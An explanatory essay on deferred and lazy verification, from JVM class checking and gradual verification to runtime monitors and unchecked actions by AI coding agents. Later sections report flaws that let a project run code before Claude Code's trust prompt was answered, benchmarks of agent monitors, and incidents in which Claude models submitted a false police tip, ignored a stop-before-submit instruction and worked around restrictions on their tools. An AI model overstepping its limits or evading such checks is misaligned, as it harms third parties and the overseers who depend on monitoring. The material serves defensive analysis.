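Most programs contain code that a given run never reaches. A lazy check saves the time an eager check would spend on that code. Java has allowed lazy checks since the 1990s.

A Java program consists of classes, each of which groups data with the functions that use it. A compiler translates the functions into bytecode, simple instructions for the Java Virtual Machine (JVM), the software that runs the program. The JVM verifies a class before it runs any of that class's code.

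### What the JVM verifies

Leroy's *Java bytecode verification* lists the main conditions that bytecode must meet. Each instruction must receive the types of data it expects. The stack, which holds intermediate results, must not overflow, and no instruction may take a value from it when it is empty. Execution must stay inside the function and never jump into the middle of an instruction. The program must store a value before reading it and initialize each object before using it.

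The verifier simulates the code with types in place of values. Suppose a function adds `a` and `b`:

| Instruction | Stack in a real run with a = 3 and b = 4 | Stack during verification |
|---|---|---|
| Push `a` | 3 | int |
| Push `b` | 3, 4 | int, int |
| Add | 7 | int |
| Store the result | Empty | Empty |

"Int" stands for any whole number in Java's permitted range, so one simulation covers every pair of inputs. If `b` were a reference to an object, the stack would hold an int and a reference before the addition. Java has no rule for adding those, so the verifier would reject the class. Without such checks, a program could use a number as a reference and access data it isn't allowed to use.

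Where two branches meet, the verifier merges the information it has gathered from each. If a variable holds a number after one branch and a reference after the other, the verifier treats it as uninitialized and rejects any later attempt to read it. The Linux kernel's verifier instead keeps the two paths separate, which is more precise but slower.

A JVM could instead check types before every instruction it executes, but it would then repeat the same checks on every pass through a loop, whereas verification does them once. Some checks, such as whether an array index is within bounds, still have to happen during the run because they depend on actual values.

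OpenJDK's *Class Loading Cleanup* (2019) gives two reasons why the compiler's checks are not enough. An attacker can write bytecode without a compiler, and a class that was correct when compiled may no longer be compatible with a newer version of another class.

### Classes, functions and single instructions

Verification is part of linking, the step that makes a loaded class ready to run. According to O'Reilly's *Linking*, an extract from the JVM specification, a JVM may choose when to link a class, provided it finishes verifying the class before initializing it. Oracle notes in its version of the specification that running a program's main function may cause the JVM to link more classes. Verification can therefore happen in the middle of a run.

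Suppose the folder script were a Java program with one class that sorts files and another that removes duplicates. A JVM that checks each class only when it is first used could finish sorting the files before detecting that the second class is incompatible with the installed version of a library.

WebAssembly, the instruction format that some sandboxes use, allows checking in even smaller units. W3C's *Implementation Limitations* (2021) permits the host software to delay validating a function until the program first calls it. The host must validate the whole function before its body starts. If the function is invalid, that call and every later call to it stop with an error.

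Dalvik, the virtual machine in early versions of Android, rejected a class immediately if it contained invalid bytecode, according to Replicant's *Dalvik Bytecode Verifier Notes*. But if an instruction would read a field that the class wasn't allowed to access, Dalvik accepted the class and raised an error only when the program reached that instruction. To do this, it copied the function and replaced the faulty instruction with one that always raises an error.

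Up to Android 1.6, Dalvik treated every such problem as fatal and rejected some classes because of code that never ran. The later design still checked code early but delayed enforcement. This avoided the false alarms, but it also let a program start after Dalvik had already found a fault in it.

Dalvik's successor, ART, verifies as many classes as it can when the user installs an app. Chromium's *class verification failures* describes a class that fails. The class calls a new system function only if the phone runs a recent version of Android. On an older phone this is safe because the call never happens, but ART can't find the function, so the class fails verification.

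ART then retries the check just before the program first uses the class, and this took several milliseconds in some cases. Apps tend to initialize most of their classes during start-up, so these delays add up while the user is waiting. The class also runs more slowly afterwards, because ART can't optimize it.

Chromium's developers moved such calls into separate helper classes. Old phones never use these classes, so ART never verifies them a second time. The tool R8 has since solved the problem for the developers. In general, programs benefit from lazy checks when they keep rarely used code in separate parts.

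### Sun's design for fully lazy linking

Even a lazy verifier may have to load classes that the program never uses. *Fully lazy linking with module-by-module verification* (Bracha, Liang and Lindholm, 2000), a patent application from Java's original developer, Sun Microsystems, gives the example of a class called BAR. One branch of a function in BAR creates an object of class B and stores it in a variable of class A. This is legal only if B is a subclass (a more specific version) of A. An ordinary verifier may load B to check this, even if the program never takes that branch.

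Sun's design delays the question:

1. While verifying BAR, the JVM notices that it needs to know whether B is a subclass of A.
2. If B is already in memory, the JVM checks immediately.
3. Otherwise, it records the condition B ≤ A, assumes for now that it is true, and continues.
4. If the program later needs B, the JVM loads it and checks the condition before using it.
5. If the program never needs B, the JVM never loads it and the condition never matters.

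Two branches can also create objects of different classes, X₁ and X₂, for later code that expects class T. The JVM then records X₁ ≤ T and X₂ ≤ T, and checks each condition when it loads the relevant class.

This design lets a program include code for a newer system and still run on an older one, as in the Android example. It also makes errors predictable, because they appear at the same point on every system. A JVM may still link classes early to save time, but if it finds a fault, the program must be able to run until it needs the faulty class.

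Waiting to report an invalid class until the program first uses it suits ordinary software, but not generated code that changes files. If the JVM discovers during sorting that the class for removing duplicates is invalid, the user would probably prefer the program to stop at once. A system that runs an agent's code could keep the lazy checks but stop the program as soon as one fails.

### The cost of checking early or late

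Suppose a program has n parts, each check costs c, and a run uses a fraction p of the parts. An eager check costs nc and a lazy one costs pnc. With 200 classes and 5 milliseconds per check:

| Share of classes used | Eager check, before the run | Lazy check, during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 ms | 100 ms, in 20 pauses |
| 50% | 1,000 ms | 500 ms, in 100 pauses |
| 90% | 1,000 ms | 900 ms, in 180 pauses |

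Lazy checking saves a lot of time only if the program leaves most of its code unused. If a program has n parts and each takes time c to check, eager checking takes nc in total. If the program uses a fraction p of its parts, and each pause adds time d, for example to start the checker, lazy checking takes pn(c + d). This is less than the eager total only if p is below c/(c + d). With c = 5 milliseconds and d = 1 millisecond, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%.

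The formulas leave out the cost of a late rejection. Suppose each class has an independent 1% chance of failing its check, and a run uses 20 of the 200 classes:

| | Eager | Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected before the start | 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 86.6% | None |
| Stopped during the run | None | 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2% |
| Allowed to finish | 13.4% | 81.8% |

The lazy check lets far more programs finish, because a fault in an unused class does no harm in that run. But it stops 18.2% of programs partway through, after an average of about nine of their 20 classes have run. Stopping partway hardly matters if a program only displays photos, but an eager check is usually worth the wait if the program deletes them.

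A mixed approach is to start the program only after checking every part that can change something, and to check each remaining part when it is first used. If 10 of the 200 classes can change files, this takes 50 milliseconds before the start and at most another 100 during the run. The program can still stop halfway because of a fault in another class, but any faulty file-changing class is found before the program starts.

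Most scripts written by agents are so short that lazy checking makes little difference, because they are quick to check and have few unused parts. Lazy checking becomes attractive when each check is slow. The proof-writing system Aria needed an average of 321 seconds per lemma, so checking all the lemmas in a 20-lemma program would take about 107 minutes. Checking only the two that a run needed would take about 11 minutes, although half of that delay could come in the middle of the job.

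### Properties of the whole program

A lazy check is useful only if its separate results, taken together, establish something about the program. Java's type checks meet this condition. The verifier examines one function at a time and assumes that all the others obey the type rules. Leroy notes that if every function passes under this assumption, the whole program is correctly typed. The reasoning isn't circular, because everything before the first violation would have obeyed the rules, so checking the function where that violation occurs would have found the fault.

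The argument needs an extra condition when classes come from different sources. A JVM can use several class loaders, the components that find classes, and two loaders may find different classes with the same name. One version of class B might keep a password private while the other makes it public. If the JVM checks another class against the public version but runs it with the private one, that class can read the password. According to Oracle, the remedy is for the JVM to record that the shared name must refer to the same class in both loaders and to raise an error if it doesn't.

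Other properties need their own conditions. Suppose two files, `holiday-photo.jpg` and `IMG1.jpg`, are identical, and a script lists all such pairs when it starts. One function deletes the newer file of each pair, here `IMG1.jpg`. Another deletes the file with the longer name, here `holiday-photo.jpg`. Either function alone leaves one copy, but if both run, they delete both files.

The script is safe if each function checks, just before each deletion, that the other copy still exists. Each function then preserves the rule "at least one copy remains" from any starting point, so the rule holds whatever order the functions run in. Loop invariants and barrier certificates rely on the same reasoning.

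A limit on a total requires a counter shared by all the parts, much like a shield's violation budget. If two functions can each delete up to 60 files, each stays within a limit of 100, but together they can delete 120. A rule against leaking private data requires a record of which data each part has read, which is why Tether attaches labels to files.

Termination is even harder to check. Suppose function F only calls function G, and G only calls F. Each finishes if the other does, so both pass under the assumption that helped with types, but the calls never end normally. The argument for types does not apply because no single instruction is the first to break the rule. A checker needs some quantity that decreases with every call, and has to compare it across both functions.

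### Keeping a verdict for the next run

A stored verdict can save more time than a lazy check. Suppose the program with 200 classes runs ten times, and each run uses a random tenth of them:

| Total checking time over ten runs | Verdicts discarded | Verdicts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 10 s | 1 s |
| Lazy | 1 s | 0.65 s |

If check results are stored between runs, the lazy check examines only the classes that at least one run has used, or 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of them. A program that runs often therefore gains little from delaying the checks. The same reasoning supports ART's checks at installation.

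In Sun's design, a tool can check each class in advance and store the remaining conditions, such as B ≤ A, with the class. An attacker could forge these records to make a harmful class look valid. To prevent this, Bracha and colleagues propose either a digital signature or a protected store. With a protected store, the JVM ignores any records that arrive with an untrusted class, checks the class itself, and keeps its own result for later runs.

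A stored verdict also depends on other code, and may no longer be valid if that code changes. Android's source code, in a copy hosted by Unplugged, contains a component that stores which classes have passed and the dependencies those verdicts rely on.

The result of a check on one part of a program may not even apply to another part. Dalvik's designers considered checking access to a field once and storing the result in a table. According to Replicant, they rejected the idea because many classes shared that table, so after one class had obtained legitimate access, every other class in the file could have used the field too.

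An agent that writes a new script for every task gains little from stored verdicts on its own code. It can still reuse verdicts on unchanged libraries if those verdicts cover how the new script uses them.

### Gradual verification

In gradual verification, a checker proves as much as it can before the program runs and inserts run-time checks for the rest. *Gradual C0* (DiVincenzo, McCormack and colleagues, 2022) applies this to C0, a simplified and safer version of the programming language C.

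In their main example, a function adds an entry to the end of a linked list, in which each entry contains the address of the next. The list must not loop back on itself, or a program following the addresses would never reach the end. A full proof that the function preserves this property takes 27 lines of extra hints, compared with 18 lines for the program and the properties the programmer cares about.

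With Gradual C0, the programmer can write a question mark for anything not yet specified. The verifier may then assume whatever it needs, as long as this does not contradict the facts it already has. It inserts a check into the program for each assumption.

| What the programmer specifies | What the verifier proves in advance | What the program checks as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conditions before and after the function | Access to the new entry is safe, and the resulting list is not empty | Memory access in the loop, and that the final list has no cycle |
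| Also how the loop uses memory | Also that memory access in the loop is safe | That the final list has no cycle |
| Everything | Everything | Nothing |

Gradual C0 places each check only on the paths that need it. In one example, a function either creates a new list or adds to an existing one, and the program stores a true-or-false value for which branch it took. It later uses this value to skip checks that the verifier has already settled for that branch.

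The run-time checks can also find errors in a specification sooner. In one case, a programmer swaps two halves of the definition of a list without cycles. The mistake becomes apparent only after three rounds of added hints with the conventional verifier Viper, but a test on a list with one entry reveals it in the first round with Gradual C0.

DiVincenzo and colleagues measured the run-time overhead of Gradual C0 on four data structures, using more than 10,000 partial specifications. Its average overhead was 11.5% to 34.4% lower than that of checking everything during the run, depending on the structure and its size.

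Individual results varied widely around the average. In the worst case, a program ran 603% slower than with full run-time checking. Such cases occurred when programmers had written less than a fifth of the specification, and the authors attribute them to unoptimized bookkeeping and measurement error. Adding to a specification could also slow a program, because each new property needs a run-time check until the verifier has enough information to prove it. The overhead reached zero only when the specification was complete.

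The authors therefore recommend fully specifying the code that runs most often and keeping the boundary between proved and unproved code in parts that rarely run. Their comparison used an unoptimized version of full run-time checking, so an optimized one might narrow the gap.

Like a late rejection, an inserted check can fail after the program has already made a change. In the list example, the program tests for cycles after changing the list, so if the test fails, the program stops but the faulty list already exists. If an action is hard to reverse, the check has to come before it. A tool for the folder script could prove in advance that every path lies inside the downloads folder, and compare the two files immediately before each deletion. Gradual C0 can't do this because it does not yet support text or arrays.

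### Checking a certificate along the way

A learned policy has no functions to check one by one, but the machine it controls visits only a small part of its possible states. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore verify a neural barrier certificate only at states the machine may soon reach. The certificate is a trained network that marks out a region the machine should never leave.

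A simple calculation shows the potential saving. Suppose d variables describe the state, each between 0 and 1. Let L limit how quickly the system and the certificate can change from one state to the next, and let c now be the required precision instead of a cost. A checker can cover the space with a grid of points c/L apart. The whole space needs about (L/c)^d points, while a path across it needs only about L/c. If L/c is 100:

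| State variables | Points for the whole space | Points along one path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 100 |

At a million points per second, checking the whole six-variable space would take 11.6 days, and checking only the path would take a ten-thousandth of a second. The actual reduction in time is smaller because nobody knows the exact path in advance and a longer path needs more points.

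The monitor therefore checks every state the machine could reach within a short time. It calculates this reachable set from a model of the machine and the limits on its commands, such as the maximum thrust, so it does not need the policy's weights. The set widens as the monitor checks further ahead.

If the cone contains no unsafe state, the monitor has nothing more to check at that step. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the edge of the certified region. A ReLU network is linear within each piece of the state space, so the monitor can check the certificate one piece at a time. It starts with the piece at the edge and continues to its neighbours, skipping those it has already verified.

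### Why the monitor looks 2ε + h ahead

A JVM can pause a program while it verifies a class, but a drone keeps moving while the monitor calculates, so the monitor has to allow for this delay. If ε is the time between two observations and h is the time the fallback controller needs to make the machine safe, the monitor must check a period of 2ε + h and finish within ε.

Suppose ε is 0.1 seconds and h is 2 seconds, so each check covers 2.2 seconds:

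| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The monitor observes the machine and starts check A, which covers the period up to 2.2 s |
| 0.1 s | Check A has passed. The monitor starts check B, which covers the period up to 2.3 s |
| 0.2 s | Check B has failed, so the fallback takes over |

The fallback starts at 0.2 seconds, and check A still covers the next 2 seconds, exactly as long as the fallback needs. One ε allows for the time taken to calculate check A, and the other for the time the machine relies on A while the monitor calculates B. If check A had covered only 2 seconds, the fallback would have had 1.8 seconds left.

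The proof also assumes that someone has verified the first ε + h seconds (here 2.1 seconds) before the machine starts, so even this lazy method needs a small eager check.

### The satellite experiment

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation in which one satellite approaches another and has to stay within a permitted region. Six variables describe its position and speed, and the controller issues a command every 100 milliseconds. The authors first tried to verify four certificates completely:

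| Certificate network | Result of the full check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid | 50 s |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid | 253 s |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No result | Stopped after 2 hours |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid | 6 s |

They then ran the monitor from 323 random starting states, looking between 4 and 20 seconds ahead. It took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average and raised no alarms for the two valid certificates. For the other two, the number of runs with a violation rose as the monitor looked further ahead:

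| Time checked ahead | 8 layers of 16 neurons | 16 layers of 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 5 |
| 8 s | 26 | 31 |
| 12 s | 63 | 68 |
| 16 s | 113 | 124 |
| 20 s | 164 | 181 |

According to the paper's text, the monitor found no violations when it looked less than about 7 seconds ahead, which conflicts with the five runs in each column at 4 seconds. For the 8-layer network, the runs with and without violations also add up to fewer than 323 at the longer horizons. These discrepancies make the exact counts less certain, but the upward trend is clear.

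A violation here means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go. The satellite may not be about to leave the permitted region, and the certificate may still hold along its actual path. Looking further ahead gives more warning but also checks more states that the satellite will never visit. With a 20-second lookahead, a fallback would have taken over in about half of the runs.

The monitor is most useful for the 8-layer network, since the full check produced no answer in two hours. For the 16-layer network, the full check found a fault in 6 seconds, before any flight. A full check can also use less computing time in the long run. The smallest certificate took 50 seconds, which is as much computing time as the monitor uses in about 21 minutes of flight when it looks 20 seconds ahead, and the result covers every later flight with the same policy and physics.

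The guarantee requires every check to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the measured times are averages. Near the edge of the certified region, the monitor may have to check many more pieces, so the slowest checks could come when the satellite is closest to danger. The authors acknowledge this and suggest running overlapping checks in parallel if one takes too long, but the monitor then has to look further ahead, and the calculation time still needs a known limit.

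They also warn that a fallback may not act in time if the system is already close to leaving the region. Their test used a simplified, linear model of the satellite's motion. The method can work with more complicated physics only if other tools can calculate reliable reachable sets and check the certificate on them quickly enough.

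## How long does unchecked behaviour last, and what has happened in that time?

Java's lazy linking makes a program wait for each verdict, but a deferred check lets it carry on. The number of actions the program takes in the meantime is roughly its action rate multiplied by the delay:

n ≈ r × d

An agent that acts every two seconds takes about five actions during a 10-second check. The delay d is the length of the unchecked window, including any time before anyone starts to look. In the longest recorded cases, nearly all of the delay was time when nobody was looking.

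The result also depends on what counts as an action. If one of the agent's five actions starts a script that handles 200 files a second, and the script runs for the last eight seconds of the check, it handles 1,600 files.

A high action count n does not necessarily mean serious harm. The total harm is at most n × w, where w is the harm from the worst action the agent's permissions allow, and w usually varies far more than n. An agent that can send email or delete the only backup can do more damage in one action than an agent that can only rename files in a spare copy of a folder does in 5,000.

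Shortening the delay still reduces the risk. If one action in 1,000 would be disastrous, the probability of at least one disaster in n actions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. At one action every two seconds, that is 4.9% during a 100-second check (50 actions) and 0.5% during a 10-second check (five actions). Removing permission for the disastrous action reduces the probability to zero, whatever the delay.

The count matters most when harm builds up gradually. A script that uploads a gigabyte of private photos at 10 megabytes per second takes 100 seconds, so stopping it after 10 seconds limits the leak to about a tenth of the photos. That would be too late to protect a password, which fits into the first request.

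### Opening a project or installing a package

Unchecked code can run before the user thinks anything is running. Many package installers run scripts supplied by the package's author. If an agent installs a missing library that its script needs, a stranger's code may run before the script does, and checking the script's own text then is too late to stop it. Opening a project can also run unchecked code, because the project's settings may include commands that the development tool runs when it starts.

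When a user opens a project's folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws they found in this step. They reported the flaws to Anthropic, which has fixed all three.

| Flaw | What could happen | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project hooks | Commands from the project ran once the user accepted a general prompt, without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
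| CVE-2025-59536 | Code from the project could run before the user answered the prompt | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Data could leave the computer before the user answered the prompt | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

With the two flaws that have CVE numbers, which identify publicly recorded vulnerabilities, a user could read the prompt, correctly decide not to trust the project, and still be too late. Rashidi compares CVE-2025-59536 to a race in which an action can happen before the check meant to control it has finished.

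The data that CVE-2026-21852 put at risk included the user's API key, a password that programs use to reach Anthropic's service. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that an attacker with such a key could read and delete files that a whole team shared there. A single request was enough to leak the key, so a faster deferred check would hardly have helped.

Anthropic fixed these two flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it starts any add-on servers from the project or sends any requests to Anthropic's service. For the hooks, Anthropic made the warning more explicit.

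Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated the flaws on their own machines and report no real victims. The fixes took between 19 and 61 days, but users were exposed for longer, because the flaws existed before anyone reported them and remained on each computer until its owner updated the software. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists 2.0.65 as the first safe version and states that computers with automatic updates already have it.

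Similar problems have appeared since. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), a record from March, describes another flaw in Claude Code, now fixed, that could put a user into a permissive mode without showing the trust prompt. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, entrants had to attack coding agents through ordinary use, such as opening a web page or a project, and persuading the model to misbehave was not enough. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although the developers already knew about several of those in Claude Code and Codex.

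### Loading a saved model

A model file in Python's pickle format can run code because it contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call functions. This lets programmers save almost any object, but it also means a file can contain the right weights plus an unrelated function call. That call runs while the file loads, before the network computes any output, so an engineer who loads the drone's network only to count its layers still runs it.

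A scanner can read a model file's instructions without following them and report suspicious calls. If it relies on a denylist, it misses any dangerous function that nobody thought to list. A scanner that permits only a short list of known functions is safer but rejects some unusual, harmless models. Either kind of scanner must interpret the file exactly as the loader does, or it may approve a file without examining everything the loader will run.

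Weights-only loading removes most of the risk that opening a model file will run malicious code. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has a restricted loader that allows only the few functions needed to rebuild tables of numbers and other simple data. This loader became the default in version 2.6, released in 2025, which also fixed a flaw that had let malicious files run code despite the restriction. The safetensors format goes further by storing only the numbers and a short description of their names, types and arrangement. These files contain no instructions to run, although a bug in the software that reads them could still cause problems.

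A network also needs code that defines how its layers connect. If that code comes with the download, loading the model may run a stranger's program even when the weights are in a safe format.

Weights-only loading ensures that a policy network cannot affect anything before it produces its first output, which leaves time to verify it or put a guard in place. It does not make the policy safe, because a network that flies a drone into the ground also consists of ordinary numbers and loads without any warning.

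### When the checked thing changes before its use

Even if a check finishes before the program acts, its result may be wrong by then because what it examined has changed. For example, the folder script might compare two photos, find them identical and delete one two seconds later. If the user edits the other photo during those two seconds, no copy of the original is left.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in AI agents. Their TOCTOU-Bench, named after the phrase "time of check to time of use", draws on an existing collection of tasks in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, chat messages, travel bookings and office files. They kept the 66 tasks that required at least two tool calls and did not involve a hidden malicious instruction. They manually labelled 56 of these as vulnerable because one call read information and a later call relied on it being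 unchanged. The label means a change between the two calls could cause an error, not that the agent made one.

They tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | A model rephrases the task to discourage checking first and acting later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
| Monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor looks for those pairs | Found 25% of the vulnerable reference plans and 14% of the agent's own |
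| Joining tools | Software combines a risky pair into one tool | The average gap between calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the chat tasks |

The monitor did barely better than guessing on the agent's own plans, scoring 0.57 where random guesses score 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to the labels, which GPT-4o based only on the tools' descriptions. Whether a pair of tools is dangerous also depends on the request and the plan.

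With all three defences together, the share of vulnerable runs fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of only about three runs, from eight to five. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans found by hand, which are 83% of the total. It probably includes only runs that the automatic monitor recognised, because 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

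The shorter gap is a clearer gain, at least against accidents. If other people change a shared file about once a minute at random times, the probability of a change during the gap falls from 2.8% at 1.70 seconds to about 0.12% at 0.07 seconds. But an attacker who can try 1,000 times at random moments would still have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once with the shorter gap, and one who can predict when the check happens would need fewer attempts.

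Joining two tools saves time mostly by skipping the model's interpretation of the first result. This works if the next step follows automatically, such as reading a list of channels and posting to all of them. But if the model has to read a message and decide whom to invite, joining the tools would remove that decision.

### Keeping a verdict valid

A system can keep a verdict valid by tying it to the exact content that was checked. It can store the verdict with a cryptographic hash of that content, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the content does. Before the run, the system recalculates the hash and does not start the run if the hash differs. It should then run the same copy that it hashed, because if it opens the file a second time, someone could replace the file between the comparison and the run.

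The fingerprint must cover everything the verdict depends on. For the folder script, this means the 20 lines, the modules they import and, if the check used them, the files in the folder. For the drone, it means the network's weights and the flight software's settings. If engineers retrain the network after proving it safe, the proof doesn't cover the new network, even if the file name is the same. A web page is harder to cover because its owner can change it at any time, so the system has to save a copy and give the program that copy.

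Another method is to make the check and the action a single operation that nothing can interrupt. With many databases, a program can request that a record be updated only if its version number has not changed since the program read it. With operating systems, it can request that a file be created only if no file of that name exists. Otherwise the request fails, and the program can start again. The folder script could approximate this by moving both photos into a folder that no other program can use, comparing them there, and only then deleting one. Tether similarly applies the changes it has already examined instead of running the command again.

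If a system can do neither, it can repeat the check after every change and once more just before the action. Rechecking shortens the time between the check and the action but does not eliminate it. It also works badly for things that change constantly, because each result may be out of date before the program can use it.

### Running code while the model is still writing it

Some systems start running code before there is a complete program to check. *Executing as You Generate* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Eager, a system that runs the first statements of a Python script while the model writes the rest.

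Language models normally write text from left to right and never go back to change it, so Eager can treat a finished statement as final. It parses the text as it arrives and sends each complete statement to a Python session that keeps earlier variables. Some statements only look complete, such as a function whose next line has not arrived, so Eager waits for the next token (a word or part of a word) to check whether the statement is finished.

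Let gᵢ be the moment when the model finishes writing statement i, and eᵢ the time the statement takes to run. Ignoring small overheads, the statement finishes at

tᵢ = max(gᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) + eᵢ

because it has to wait both for its own text and for the previous statement. If a script has four statements that each take 1 second to write and 0.5 seconds to run, the usual method takes 4 + 2 = 6 seconds. With Eager, the first three statements run while the model is still writing, so the total is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 seconds.

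Sun and colleagues tested Eager with seven models on four sets of tasks, mostly data analysis and plotting. On runs without errors, it reduced the total time by up to 37.3%, from 1.44 to 0.90 seconds. The reduction was largest for fast models, because running the code takes up more of their total time. A slower model took about 28 seconds to write scripts that ran in a quarter of a second, and Eager reduced its total time by less than 1%.

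When a statement failed, Eager could stop the model immediately, which reduced the time by up to 75%. On the data tasks, giving models only the part of the script before the error also raised their repair success rates by up to 44 percentage points. But on tasks that required a particular library version, using the partial script lowered some models' success rates by up to 15 points.

The price is that no check of the complete script can finish before the script starts. In the example with four statements, the first one starts three seconds before the last line exists. A checker can still enforce a rule such as "never upload a private file", because it can examine each new statement together with all the earlier ones. Other checks need the ending:

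- a proof that the final result is correct
- a trial run of the whole script on a copy of the data
- a person's approval of the full text
- a rule about later steps, for example that the script closes every connection it opens

These checks can still take place, but only as deferred checks.

To limit the risk, Eager goes back to waiting for the model to finish writing when it finds a statement that could affect the outside world, such as one that changes files, starts other programs or uses the network. It does the same for code that depends on timing and for statements that turn text into new code. But the filter looks only for names in the syntax tree, and its default list consists of modules from Python's standard library. A function in another package that saves a file or contacts a website could therefore run early unless someone adds it to the list. Waiting also has no effect on statements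 that have already run.

*Executing as You Generate* measures speed and repair, but not how often this filter misses something. *Grammar-Guided Incremental Method for Efficient LLM-Generated Code Execution* (2026) tested a similar method with six models on 113 short programming tasks. The first output came sooner for every model, typically by 0.2 to 0.45 seconds for five and by almost 8 seconds for the sixth. The paper leaves security constraints to future research. Its test prompts included instructions not to import anything or turn text into code, so the results are weak evidence about scripts that can change files.

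### Delays of weeks and months

Some unchecked behaviour lasts far longer than any technical check, because nobody is looking for it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions that Claude models had taken on real websites and servers. The models had submitted sensitive forms, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and their own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

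In one of them, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives most of the dates:

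| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it and shuts down the automated testing process | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic informs the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 3.1 million actions in 72 days, but here the problem came from a single tip submitted through a website form. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so the recipient's check stopped it, not one by the company running the model. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

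A faster check might not have stopped the model from submitting the form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not forbid submitting forms. A monitor that enforced exactly those instructions would have approved the tip. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

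In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. A guard that held every submission until someone approved it would not have depended on the model's guess about the next page.

Anthropic took even longer to find other incidents. It began reviewing transcripts of its hacking tests on 23 July 2026, and says the earliest incidents it found dated from April. It stopped all such tests on the day it found signs of a problem. Nearly all of the delay, about three months, came before the review began.

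That review missed an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a group of tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A quick scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This result is reassuring about past behaviour, but up to seven months had passed before the search took place.

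To act sooner, Anthropic now uses a classifier during its tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the classifier as looking for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. If it detects such an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The attempts it recognises therefore spend no time unchecked. It probably would not have recognised the false tip, because the model was supposed to be on the internet and was filling in an ordinary form. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

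## Can the effects of unchecked code be held back or undone?

A deferred check is much safer if nothing the program does becomes final before the verdict. The system keeps the program's effects provisional, for example by changing a copy of the files, and later accepts or discards them. The delay before the verdict then matters much less, at least for effects the system can hold back or undo. Tether does this for each command.

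In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that people should judge what an agent's action did rather than read the code beforehand, though they accept that for some work, such as an audit report, the process matters too. Their system, GoEX, relies on undoing bad actions and limiting the damage from those it cannot undo. For example, a user can let an agent read email but not send it.

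GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change:

| | Reverse command | Open transaction |
|---|---|---|
| When the change takes effect | Immediately | When the user accepts it |
| How undo works | A language model writes a second command to reverse the first | The database discards the provisional change |
| Other users | Can carry on | May have to wait |
| Reliability | Depends on the model | Guaranteed by the database |

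An undo command can easily be wrong. Suppose a script marks all 100 orders in a table as "shipped", and 40 of them already had that status. Marking all 100 as "not shipped" would then give those 40 orders the wrong status. GoEX first tries the undo command on a small test database, but a model also designs that database, which may not include an order that has already shipped. Patil and colleagues describe GoEX's design but don't report how often its undo commands work.

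### A script with three kinds of effect

Suppose a shop's agent writes a script to handle a complaint. The script corrects a price in two files, changes an order in a shared database from "paid" to "refunded", and emails the customer.

| Effect | Type | How to undo it | Must it wait for the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the price files | Reversible | Restore the old files | No, if the script edits a copy |
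| Changing the database row | Repairable by a second action | Change the row back to "paid" | Yes, if anyone could act on the new value |
| Sending the email | Irreversible | A second email can only correct or apologise for the first | Yes |

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the action. The database change is reversible while its transaction is open, but only repairable once other programs can read it. Deleting an email is reversible if the system saves a copy first. A drone's motor commands are irreversible but usually can't be delayed, so learned policies need a fallback controller instead.

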